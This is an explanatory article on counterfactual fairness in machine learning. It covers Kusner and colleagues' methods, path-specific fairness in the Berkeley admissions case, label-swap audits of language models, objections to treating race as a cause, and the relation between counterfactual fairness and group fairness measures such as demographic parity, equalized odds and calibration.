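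The learning algorithm, which Kusner and colleagues call FairLearning, works as follows when *U* is uncertain:

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of *U* from its distribution given that person's *x* and *a*. If this distribution has no convenient formula, a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo can generate the draws.
2. Replace each person's record with several copies, one for each drawn value of *U*.
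3. Fit a predictor of *Y* that takes only *U* and the observed non-descendants of *A* as inputs.
4. For a new person, infer *U* from *x* and *a* in the same way and report the average prediction over its possible values.

The last step weakens the guarantee when *U* remains uncertain. Suppose a school sees only whether 2*A* + *U* reached a pass mark of 2, where *U* is standard normal, and the predictor is *Ŷ* = *U*. For someone in group 1 who passed, the school reports the average of *U*, which is about 0.80. In group 0 this person would probably have failed, and the school would then have reported about −0.06. The lemma applies to the function of *U*, but the reported average also depends on what the school can infer about *U* from the record, which can change with the group.

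More recent methods replace hand-written equations with neural networks. Kher and colleagues train one network to generate *X* from *A* and *U*, and another to draw values of *U* that fit a person's record. Together, the networks produce counterfactual records for training the predictor. Many sets of equations can fit the same data, so they also favour counterfactual records that stay close to the actual ones. This preference is an additional assumption that cannot be checked against the data.

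### The 2017 law school results

Kusner and colleagues trained four predictors of first-year grades on 80% of the law school data and tested them on the rest. They measured each predictor's error by its root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the grades.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | LSAT, college grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, college grades | 0.894 |
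| Fair, level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, level 3 | Error terms of LSAT and college grades | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were 6.4% and 5.2% higher than the full predictor's. The small differences in the table are less reassuring than they look, because none of the four predicted grades well. The grades are z-scores, so predicting the average for everyone would give an error of around 1.

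Kusner and colleagues measured prediction error on real students but tested fairness only on students generated from the fitted level 2 model. The test can show that the full and unaware predictors are unfair if the model is right, but it can't show whether the fair predictors would be fair to real applicants. They defend the approach as standard in causal inference, where researchers usually test a method on simulated data that meet its assumptions. They leave checking those assumptions to a separate step.

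Kusner and colleagues' second application shows how much can depend on that step. They modelled 38,609 stops of men by New York police in 2014. Officers arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. In the model, race and a hidden variable called "criminality" affect arrests, searches and the use of force. The researchers assume that criminality is independent of race. They present the analysis as an illustration and do not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model.

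### Path-specific fairness and the Berkeley admissions

The definition so far removes every effect of *A* on the prediction, but some of these effects may be acceptable. The usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. Within departments, however, admission rates for men and women did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

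Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, without regard to sex. A woman applied to the second but would have applied to the first had she been a man. Her chance of admission would then have been 60% instead of 20%, so the decisions violate counterfactual fairness. If we regard her choice of department as her own, we would instead consider her chance had she been a man and still applied to the second department. That chance is also 20%, so there is no unfairness.

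Kusner and colleagues define a path-specific version of their criterion for such cases. The modeller first decides which paths from *A* to the outcome are unfair. Let *F* be the features that lie on none of these paths, and *f* their actual values. The requirement becomes

P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a, F←f</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a′, F←f</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

so the features in *F* keep their actual values when *A* changes. At Berkeley, *F* is the choice of department, and the only unfair path is the direct one from sex to admission.

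A predictor can satisfy this by removing only the unfair part of a feature. Silva describes a case where *A* affects *X*, and both affect another feature, *Z*, but only the direct effect of *A* on *Z* is unfair. If *Z* = *X* + 2*A* + *U*<sub>Z</sub>, the predictor may use *X* as it is, but must replace *Z* with *Z* − 2*A*.

Data cannot settle which paths are fair. Kusner and colleagues accept the path through choice of department as fair if we interpret that choice as under the applicant's control, despite any cultural influences on it. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from the departments with more places would call that path unfair and go back to the original criterion.

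Even after we choose the paths, the data may not show whether decisions were fair. If nothing unobserved affects both the choice of department and admission, then path-specific fairness implies equal admission rates for men and women within each department. But state of residence could affect both, as the statistician William Kruskal pointed out in an exchange about the original study. So could technical skills. Comparing rates within departments can then mislead, because the men and women who chose a department may differ in ways that affect admission.

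Bhadane and colleagues derived a condition that can still be tested if such common causes exist. For each department, they calculate the share of all men who applied there and were admitted, and the same share of all women, and keep the larger. They do the same for those who applied there and were rejected. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the two numbers add up to at most 1. If nearly all men applied to one department and were admitted, and nearly all women applied there and were rejected, the sum would be close to 2, which would reveal unfairness.

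The data for the six largest departments satisfied the condition, with no violation in a million simulated draws. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that these data cannot show whether admissions were fair, whereas the original study had found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committee. The test is also weak, because the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the applicants of one sex chose the same department, which is unlikely when there are several large departments.

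### Swapping a label is a different test

Many audits change a name or group label in a predictor's input and keep everything else the same. In the insurance example, this test gives the opposite result to counterfactual fairness. For the driver with *A* = 1 and *X* = 3, changing only the label to 0 raises the fair prediction, 3*X* − 6*A*, from 3 to 9, so it fails the test. The unfair prediction, 1.5*X*, stays at 4.5 and passes.

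Label swapping is in effect a path-specific test that treats every effect through *X* as fair, which is sometimes the right test to use. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers randomly put white- or Black-sounding names on résumés and sent them to employers. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. This is good evidence that employers responded to the names, but the experiment doesn't measure earlier discrimination at school.

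Audits of language models often use label swaps but describe them as tests of counterfactual fairness. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the criterion as unchanged output when inputs differ only in the sensitive attribute. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses similar pairs of prompts to train models. It requires a model to behave similarly on the task rather than produce identical text, since names and pronouns can differ harmlessly.

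*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audits how urgently models would treat emergency patients, and cites Kusner and colleagues for its method. It swaps the patient's gender and first name but keeps all clinical details. Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the clearest tendency to underrate the urgency of women's cases. To separate the effects of names and gender, it ran further tests on 9,346 cases with both models. One test replaced the name with another associated with the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah".

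Such controls matter because language models can respond to any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, while paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. They recommend testing whether a swap changes the output more than a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. When they applied this test to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 results were significant. The method can still detect bias. It found a clear effect of gender on a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

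Yang and colleagues also recommend comparing the probabilities a model gives each answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer does not change, so counting changed answers would not reveal the shift.

Label swapping is more reliable with better controls, but it still does not test counterfactual fairness. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which uses language models to simulate how different groups respond to misinformation, warns that a model whose answers rarely change may still encode demographic effects indirectly. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a language model to change both a person's attribute and every feature that this would plausibly affect, then compares the changes with a causal graph estimated from the data. This comes closer to the definition, but the counterfactuals depend on the language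 model's implicit causal assumptions. The estimated graph is only a rough check on them, and the paper does not treat agreement with it as evidence of exact causal effects.

### Equations that no one can fully test

Data and experiments do not fully determine the structural equations, so a predictor may be fair in one model and unfair in another that fits equally well. Silva mentions the statistician Philip Dawid, who calls counterfactual assumptions metaphysical, though Dawid too accepts that counterfactuals have some uses.

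One could avoid these assumptions by requiring only interventional parity, which means that the predictions for the whole population have the same distribution whichever value *A* is set to. Kusner and colleagues reply that this would allow a predictor to discriminate strongly against half of the people and in favour of the other half, as long as the effects cancelled out. Anyone who denies this is happening is already making a counterfactual claim, and Kusner and colleagues would rather have such claims stated openly. Their argument is a good reason to want an individual criterion, but it doesn't make the chosen equations more likely to be true.

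A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of answers that the data allow. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, first find the causal graphs compatible with the data and discard those that contradict expert knowledge. For each remaining graph, they sample many sets of equations and background distributions that could have produced the data, and compute the fairness measure for each set. With enough data, the resulting interval covers every value that remains possible under the assumptions. The method works for variables with a limited number of categories and does not assume linear equations.

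They applied it to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They divided differences in the score into direct effects of an attribute, indirect effects through variables such as prior convictions, and spurious differences from common causes such as birthplace. They found a spurious difference towards higher scores for African-Americans, and that being older directly lowered the score. Counterfactual fairness does not count a spurious difference as unfair, even though the groups receive different scores, because the difference is not an effect of changing a person's race.

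### Can race and sex be causes?

A deeper objection is that "the same person, but of another race" may not describe anything. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the problem is that a causal test changes one thing about a person and leaves the rest the same. On the widely held view that race is socially constructed, it consists of a history of social relations and meanings, so it also shapes what a person's other traits mean. Treating race as a trait that can be changed separately reduces it to signs such as skin colour. The objection does not rest on the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, which experimenters can get around by changing names or photographs.

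Mossé and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of changing only a person's race using the example of a job applicant named Jamal who attended Howard University, a historically Black university. If we change the applicant's race to white but keep the name and degree, both now have a different social meaning, and if we change those too, we have changed more than race.

Kasirzadeh and Smart apply this criticism to counterfactual fairness. They distinguish three views of race: that it is biological, that it does not exist, and that it is socially constructed. They argue that only the biological view fits easily with setting a person's race to another value, and this view is scientifically outdated. Kusner and colleagues had pointed to experiments with names as interventions on how others perceive race, which is one aspect of it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what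 perceiving race involves. They list questions that designers should answer before using counterfactuals, such as which theory of race they use and which facts about a person they hold fixed, but do not propose a ban.

Silva dismisses the general argument in a footnote, arguing that some meaningful aspect of race could still be a cause even though race has many components and no single intervention controls them all. Two philosophical papers give more detailed replies.

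Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that the résumé experiments change a signal of race, not race itself, and that the results are informative because employers treat the name as a reliable signal. This explains how such experiments can detect discrimination even if race is socially constructed. However, it defends label swapping more than counterfactual fairness. Weinberger notes that when we ask whether an employer discriminated against a candidate last week, we are presumably not asking what would have happened had the candidate lived their whole life as a person of another race. Correcting an LSAT score for the effects of race requires answering a question much closer to the one about a whole life.

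Mossé and colleagues treat race as a summary of many lower-level attributes and relations. They compare it to the color red in the example of a bird that pecks at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it pecked because the object was red or because it was crimson. The object can't stop being red unless its shade changes, and similarly, changing someone's race means changing some of the attributes that constitute it. The modeller must state which ones, and different choices can lead to different verdicts about discrimination.

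Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine what they describe as the predominant view in causal inference, which defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and equates it with discrimination. They note that studies based on this view could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court. Phenomenal World (2019) suggests that path-specific methods might in theory account for the institutions that make race matter, but observes that these methods still treat race as a variable that can be switched on and off at the top of a causal diagram.

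The reply from Mossé and colleagues seems the most useful for counterfactual fairness, because it turns the objection into a requirement that modellers specify what a counterfactual includes. In the law school model, they would have to say whether "had this student been white" includes having attended a better-funded school. Until they answer such questions and defend their answers, calling a predictor fair with respect to race has no definite meaning.

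### The disability example

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, raise a problem that remains even if we accept these counterfactuals. Most models in this field assume that the sensitive attribute is exogenous. In the law school case, this implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would on average have resembled the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education. Most of the men at college then would probably not have been there had they been born female, and so would have had no college grades.

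Their other example is a disability that lets people study only half as long each day. Someone who gets good enough grades to apply to law school despite this is probably exceptional. But the usual model predicts that, without the disability, these applicants would have looked like average applicants who don't have it. A predictor that is fair under this model would treat them as average.

Silva replies that counterfactual fairness does recognise such applicants. Suppose two applicants have the same score, and only one is disabled. If the disability can only lower scores, then without it the disabled applicant would have scored at least as high as the other. A fair predictor that rises with the scores a person would get both with and without the disability must therefore rank the disabled applicant at least as high.

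A small calculation shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose ability *U* takes the values 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 equally often in both groups, people with the disability and people without it. The disability lowers the score by 10, and only people who score at least 60 apply.

| Applicants | Abilities | Scores | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the disability | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 75 |
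| With the disability | 70, 80, 90 | 60, 70, 80 | 70 |

A level 3 model fitted only to data on the applicants estimates that the disability lowers scores by 5 points, although the true effect is 10. It treats a disabled applicant with a score of 70 like a non-disabled applicant with 75. As Silva argued, this is better than treating them like a non-disabled applicant with 70, but their true ability is 80. The model makes the error that Fawkes and colleagues describe, because it treats the two groups as equally able when the disabled applicants have an average ability of 80 and the others 75.

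The fault lies in the fitted model, since the definition would give the right answer with the true equations. Silva agrees that selection is a serious problem and recommends the paper by Fawkes and colleagues. They prove that a model of the usual kind can reproduce the true counterfactuals only if the attribute is still exogenous among the people in the data. If it isn't, a modeller needs to know how people entered the data, which usually requires information about those who never applied.

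Silva also points out that a student with the disability still has only half the time to study after being admitted, so the school may be offering a place to someone who is more likely to fail. A better model would not solve this problem. Silva argues that institutions should carry more of that risk, for example by making it easy to transfer to a programme that suits the student better.

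## When counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity

A counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity if the sensitive attribute *A* is exogenous, which here means that *A* is independent of the background variables *U* that, together with *A*, determine all the other variables. If the people in one group had belonged to the other, their characteristics would then have had the same distribution as those of the people actually in it, as in a trial that assigns treatment by coin toss.

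### The proof

Let *Ŷ*<sub>a</sub> be the prediction that results from setting a person's *A* to *a*, and *Ŷ*<sub>a′</sub> the prediction that results from setting it to *a*′.

1. Divide group *a* by record. The share of the group that receives a prediction *y* is an average over its records: P(*Ŷ*<sub>a</sub> = *y* | *A* = *a*) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(*X* = *x* | *A* = *a*) · P(*Ŷ*<sub>a</sub> = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*).
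2. Apply counterfactual fairness to each record, which allows us to replace *Ŷ*<sub>a</sub> with *Ŷ*<sub>a′</sub> in every term. The sum then equals P(*Ŷ*<sub>a′</sub> = *y* | *A* = *a*).
3. Use exogeneity. With *A* fixed at *a*′, the prediction depends only on *U*, and *U* has the same distribution in both groups. Therefore P(*Ŷ*<sub>a′</sub> = *y* | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>a′</sub> = *y* | *A* = *a*′).
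4. Return to the actual predictions. Setting *A* to the value it already has changes nothing, so *Ŷ*<sub>a</sub> is the actual prediction in group *a*, and *Ŷ*<sub>a′</sub> is the actual prediction in group *a*′. This gives P(*Ŷ* = *y* | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = *y* | *A* = *a*′), which is demographic parity.

If *X* is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. If the predictor adds its own random noise, step 3 also requires that noise to be independent of *A*.

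Fawkes and colleagues published this result in 2022. Rosenblatt and Witter proved it independently and learned of the earlier paper after posting their own draft.

In the car insurance example, the fair prediction 3*U* has mean 3 and variance 9 in both groups, as the theorem requires. The unfair prediction 1.5*X* averages 1.5 in group 0 and 4.5 in group 1.

Steps 1 and 2 show, without assuming exogeneity, that moving everyone in a group to the other group would leave the distribution of their predictions unchanged. The same is then true of the whole population, so every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies interventional parity. Only step 3 connects this result to a comparison of the actual groups.

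Rosenblatt and Witter point out that the theorem also works as a test. If *A* is exogenous and the predictions violate parity, the predictor can't be counterfactually fair, whatever the structural equations are. Bhadane and colleagues use Pearl's rules for interventions to prove the same implication for the Berkeley admissions. Berkeley admitted a larger share of men than of women, so its decisions violated the original counterfactual fairness criterion if sex was exogenous among the applicants. This is true even if a hidden factor affected both the choice of department and admission, as long as that factor was independent of sex. The gap in admission rates does not rule out path-specific fairness.

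### When the attribute shares a cause with other variables

Suppose half of all families settled in the north of a country and half in the south, and their descendants still live there. People from northern families belong to group 0 with probability 70%, and people from southern families with probability 30%. Let *R* = 1 for people who live in the north. Then *R* = 1 for 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, although changing a person's group would not change where they live.

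A lender that approves all northerners and no one else uses the predictor *Ŷ* = *R*. This predictor is counterfactually fair because *R* is a non-descendant of *A*, yet it approves 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. Step 3 of the proof fails because, if everyone in group 0 had belonged to group 1, 70% of them would still live in the north, compared with 30% of the people who actually belong to group 1. Interventional parity holds because the lender would approve half of the population whichever group everyone belonged to.

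In Rho and colleagues' terminology, this difference is spurious, but it still has consequences for people who can't get a loan. *Fair Enough?* (2023) gives an example from Boston, where the availability of same-day delivery depended on the neighbourhood. The paper suggests that residents' ethnicity and neighbourhood share an earlier cause.

The lender's rule would violate counterfactual fairness if the causal graph had an arrow from group *A* to region *R*, even if the data on groups and regions were unchanged. Kusner and colleagues drew such an arrow, from race to neighbourhood, in their example about arrests. An arrow seems right if landlords today reject members of group 1, but if the pattern only reflects where people's ancestors settled, a shared cause seems right. For race in most countries, both probably contribute.

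### Whether to protect the causes of the attribute

One response is to treat family origin as sensitive too. The lender's rule then violates counterfactual fairness, because changing a person's family origin changes where they live. More generally, if the sensitive attributes include every cause they share with other variables, the whole set is exogenous. The theorem then guarantees parity with respect to the whole set, and therefore to *A*.

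Kusner and colleagues (2017) discuss this, with the example of a mother's race, under the heading "Ancestral closure of protected attributes". They add that one should typically expect the protected set to include the causes of *A*. Fawkes and colleagues read this as an explicit requirement and assumed it throughout their paper.

Silva replied in 2024 that it was never a requirement. According to Silva, the paragraph came out of a discussion with reviewers of an earlier submission and was meant only to show why modellers might reconsider their choice of sensitive attributes. Silva takes responsibility for the confusing presentation and suggests that the heading should have said that counterfactual fairness allows the use of *A*'s ancestors.

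The formula supports Silva's reading, since it does not mention the causes of *A*. On this reading, counterfactual fairness, an individual criterion, does not always prevent gaps between groups. If the causes of *A* are unprotected, it permits the 70% and 30% approval rates.

Protecting every cause is also difficult. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a child's race is correlated at birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the sensitive attributes moves the problem back one generation, because their race was correlated with the same things. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, illustrate a similar difficulty with Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant. If Bob were white, his parents might have been white too, or the change might have to go back to his grandparents.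 He might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. They do not try to settle which counterfactual is right.

Sex at birth is an easier case. Fawkes and colleagues treat it as exogenous in the general population because they consider it approximately random there. But most datasets contain only part of that population.

### When the data leave people out

In the disability example, both groups have the same five levels of ability, from 50 to 90, in equal numbers. Nobody at 50 applies, and the disability also keeps people at 60 from applying. If a school knows each applicant's true ability and admits everyone with at least 70, its rule is counterfactually fair, because the disability does not affect ability.

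In the whole population, three-fifths of each group have an ability of at least 70. But among applicants without the disability, only three of the four ability levels are that high, so the school admits three-quarters of them. It admits every applicant with the disability. The disability is exogenous in the population but not among the applicants.

Fawkes and colleagues show that selection does not cause this problem if changing a person's group multiplies their chance of entering the data by the same factor for everyone. The example violates this condition because the disability prevents people with an ability of 60 from applying but does not affect whether people with an ability of 70 or more apply.

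The condition can sometimes be refuted with data. Fawkes and colleagues checked it against the Adult dataset, which has records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census and which researchers often use to test methods for predicting who earns more than $50,000. Women make up 33% of the dataset but 50.9% of the population, so a woman's overall chance of inclusion was 0.475 times a man's. If that ratio held for every individual, no woman's chance could exceed 0.475, because her chance had she been a man could not exceed 1. But the dataset includes everyone in the census data who met certain rules, such as working more than zero hours. Women who met them were certain to be included, so the condition fails.

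By the same calculation, the limit is about 0.79 for the law school data and 0.42 for German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers. To show a violation there, one would have to find a type of woman whose chance of inclusion was above the limit. Failing to find one would not show that sex is exogenous in the data.

According to Fawkes and colleagues, a modeller who assumes exogeneity in a dataset should therefore defend one of three claims:

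- The data cover the whole population.
- Selection was random, or at least did not depend on the variables in a way that links *A* to the background variables.
- Selection did depend on them, but its effects cancelled exactly.

The third claim contradicts faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the causal graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. The usual argument for faithfulness is that exact cancellation is an unlikely coincidence. For some common families of distributions, including normal ones, the parameter values that produce exact cancellation have probability zero under any continuous distribution over the parameters. The argument is weaker when someone designs one effect to offset another, as policymakers sometimes do.

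When the data are selected, parity also doesn't confirm that a supposedly fair predictor is counterfactually fair. Standard models assume that *A* is exogenous in the data they fit, so any predictor that is fair under such a model satisfies parity in those data, whether or not the model's counterfactuals are true. In the disability example, the fitted level 3 model gives both groups the same average but underrates every disabled applicant. The rule based on true ability violates parity, even though it treats each applicant correctly.

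*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) proves a related result for counterfactuals that come from matching the two groups' distributions, for example by rank. A predictor that gives matched people the same prediction satisfies parity even if the causal model is wrong. Because the matching guarantees parity, parity is weak evidence that the model's counterfactuals are right.

### When the background variables have to be estimated

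Even with an exogenous attribute and a correct causal model, a predictor can fail if it has to estimate *U*. Suppose *U* is a student's knowledge, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. A test score *X* equals *U* plus normal noise whose variance is 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1, perhaps because the test's designers tried it out mainly on group 0.

To estimate *U* from a score, a school should move the score towards the average, and move it further when the test is noisier. The best estimate is *X* times the ratio of the variance of *U* to the variance of *X*. This ratio is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 in group 0 and 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 in group 1.

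| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of *X* | 2 | 4 |
| Estimate of *U* | *X*/2 | *X*/4 |
| Average estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of the estimate | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Share with true *U* above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Share with estimate above 1 | 7.9% | 2.3% |

A predictor that used the true *U* would satisfy both criteria, but the estimate satisfies neither. Its variance differs between the groups, so it violates parity, and since *A* is exogenous, the theorem implies that it is not counterfactually fair either. For example, suppose that belonging to group 1 multiplies a student's noise by √3. A student with *U* = 1 and noise of 1 scores 2 in group 0, and the school estimates their knowledge at 1. In group 1, the same student would score 2.73 and receive an estimate of 0.68.

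The averages are equal because, within each group, the best estimates have the same average as the quantity they estimate, and that quantity has the same average in both groups when *A* is exogenous. Such estimates therefore always satisfy mean parity if the model is correct. But a school that admits only students with high estimates will take fewer from the group with the noisier test, even if the groups are equally able.

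This is a problem for the FairLearning algorithm, which outputs an average over the possible values of *U*. Kusner and colleagues noted in an appendix that parity follows if *A* and *X* determine the background variables that the predictor uses, but may not otherwise. Silva later acknowledged that the appendix mixed the usual definition of parity with a less standard one and should have been clearer. Under the usual definition, a function of the true *U* satisfies parity even when the record doesn't determine *U*.

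The school could instead report a random draw from the possible values of *U* for each student. The draws would have variance 1 in both groups, which would restore parity. But two students with the same record could then receive different predictions by chance, and the distribution of a student's predictions would still depend on their group. A more accurate test for group 1 would be better.

### Equalized odds and calibration

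Demographic parity is only one of several measures that compare groups. Equalized odds requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group among people with the same outcome:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*) for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

Equality of opportunity is the half of this condition that concerns *Y* = 1. Calibration reverses the roles of prediction and outcome. Among people with the same prediction, the outcome must be equally common in each group:

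P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Ŷ* = *ŷ*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Ŷ* = *ŷ*) for every prediction *ŷ*.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also calls this condition sufficiency. When the outcome is more common in one group, no predictor can satisfy all three measures. Parity and calibration together would give both groups the same mix of predictions and the same outcome rate for each prediction, and therefore the same overall outcome rate.

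Anthis and Veitch show that the way in which *A* and *Y* become correlated determines which measure goes with counterfactual fairness. They make three assumptions:

- *A* is exogenous before any selection.
- The link between *A* and *Y* is purely spurious. This means that once we know *A* and the part of *X* that *A* does not affect, the rest of *X* tells us nothing more about *Y*.
- The data are faithful to the graph.

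A counterfactually fair predictor in their framework uses only the unaffected part of *X*. Whether that part is correlated with *A* depends on the paths between them, which are chains of arrows that may point in either direction. Two variables can be correlated only if some path between them is open. A path is closed if two arrows on it meet head to head, as in *A* → *S* ← *Y*, but looking only at people with one value of *S* opens it. For example, if a clinic tests all its wealthy patients but only those poor patients who seem ill, wealth and illness are correlated among the people it tested, even if they are independent in the population.

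| Setting | Example | How *A* and *Y* become linked | Matching measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error | Police record some groups' crimes more often | *A* affects the recorded outcome but not the true one | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Only people who had a medical test are in the data | *A* and *Y* both affect who is in the data | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | Only a bank's own customers are in the data | *A* and *X* both affect who is in the data | Calibration |

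In the first setting, suppose half of each group reoffends, and the police record all of these offences in group 1 but only half in group 0. A predictor that identifies every reoffender flags 50% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Of the people with no recorded offence, it flags a third of group 0 and nobody in group 1, so it violates equalized odds.

As an example of selection on the label, suppose half of each group is ill, and a predictor flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. The data include everyone in group 1, but only the ill people and a quarter of the healthy people in group 0. The predictor still flags ill and healthy people at the same rates in both groups, so equalized odds holds. But it flags 74% of the people in the data from group 0 and 50% of those from group 1, because a larger share of the people included from group 0 are ill.

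As an example of selection on predictors, suppose a bank's customers with low, medium and high savings repay loans 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, whatever their group. A predictor that outputs these percentages is calibrated even if the bank attracts richer customers from one group than from the other.

The proof for calibration also assumes that knowing the prediction is equivalent to knowing the unaffected part of *X*, which may not be true if the predictor only outputs yes or no. Suppose the bank approves everyone with medium or high savings, and 80% of the approved customers in group 0 have high savings but only 20% of those in group 1 do. Then 86% of the approved customers in group 0 repay and 74% of those in group 1, so the decisions are not calibrated, although they depend only on savings. Parity and equalized odds do not have this problem, because turning a score into a decision cannot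 create a correlation with *A*.

Anthis and Veitch state each pairing as an equivalence, so under measurement error, for example, parity would also imply counterfactual fairness. This converse relies heavily on faithfulness. Silva observes that designing a predictor to satisfy parity is like creating an unfaithful distribution, because the designer chooses its weights so that the effects of *A* cancel, as in the insurance formula 3*X* − 6*A*. Such cancellation may be unlikely to arise by chance in nature, but designers of fair machine learning systems often aim for it.

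### A test on the Adult data

Anthis and Veitch tested their results on the Adult data with an artificial sensitive attribute, *A*. They set *A* to 0 or 1 with equal probability for each person, and made *A* affect *X* by changing the recorded race of people with *A* = 1 to "Other" with probability 0.8. They produced three biased versions of the data, one for each setting.

To build a fair predictor, they trained an ordinary one on *X* and *A*. For each person, they averaged its predictions with *A* = 0 and *A* = 1, weighting each by the size of that group in the unbiased data. They proved that this average is counterfactually fair if the link between *A* and *Y* is purely spurious. In that case, the ordinary predictor depends only on *A* and the part of *X* that *A* does not affect, and averaging removes the dependence on *A*.

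The table shows the fair predictor's gap between the groups on each measure, where zero means that it satisfies the measure.

| Measure | Measurement error | Selection on the label | Selection on predictors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

In each setting, the gap is close to zero on the measure the theory predicts and much larger on the other two. The same method of building a fair predictor therefore leaves almost no parity gap under measurement error, but gaps of 13 and 14 percentage points under the two kinds of selection.

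They also measured accuracy on the unbiased data. In theory, under selection on predictors, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is also the most accurate of all predictors on the unbiased data. The same holds under selection on the label if the outcome is equally common in both datasets. There is no such simple guarantee for measurement error, because the predictor learns from incorrect outcomes.

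| Setting | Trained with *A* | Trained without *A* | Counterfactually fair | Trained on unbiased data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

Under measurement error, the fair predictor was the most accurate of the three trained on biased data, but it was still almost five points less accurate than the predictor trained on correct outcomes. Under selection on the label, it was about one point more accurate than the predictor that used *A* and had almost the same accuracy as the one that left *A* out. Under selection on predictors, all three were equally accurate.

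The experiment confirms that the theory works when its assumptions hold. It can't show how often they hold in practice, because the researchers assigned *A* at random and introduced one known bias at a time. A real dataset could easily combine biased records with both kinds of selection. The researchers also reported the gaps only for the fair predictor, so the experiment does not test whether a predictor that satisfies the matching measure must be counterfactually fair.

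The averaging method can do harm when the link is not purely spurious. In the insurance example, *A* affects all of *X*, so no part of *X* alone is safe to use. Averaging 3*X* − 6*A* over the two groups gives 3*X* − 3, so a driver with *U* = 1 would pay 6 in group 1 and 0 in group 0. If *A* were left out of the regression instead, the same driver would pay 4.5 and 1.5, a gap of 3 rather than 6.

### Evidence from photographs

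Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an image-editing model to change features related to sex, such as facial hair and the jawline, in real photographs of faces. Human annotators removed the poor edits, which left 230 images from the CelebA collection and 144 from LFW. They measured counterfactual unfairness by how often a classifier's answer changed after the edit, and the violation of equalized odds by the largest gap between the sexes among people with the same true label.

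One training method trains a classifier to give the same answer before and after an edit to the image. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, this reduced the share of changed answers from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the gap in equalized odds rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points. On LFW, where the task was to recognise smiling, the share fell from 18.1% to 9.2% and the gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points. These classifiers are not perfectly fair in either sense, so they are not strict counterexamples to a theorem, but they show that one criterion can improve while the other worsens.

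Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which are correlated with the edited features but not caused by them. The classifier can still use hair length, just as the lender could use the region. They prove that the gap for a counterfactually fair classifier is limited by how much its predictions depend on such features. They also report that classifiers satisfied both criteria when a further training method reduced this dependence.

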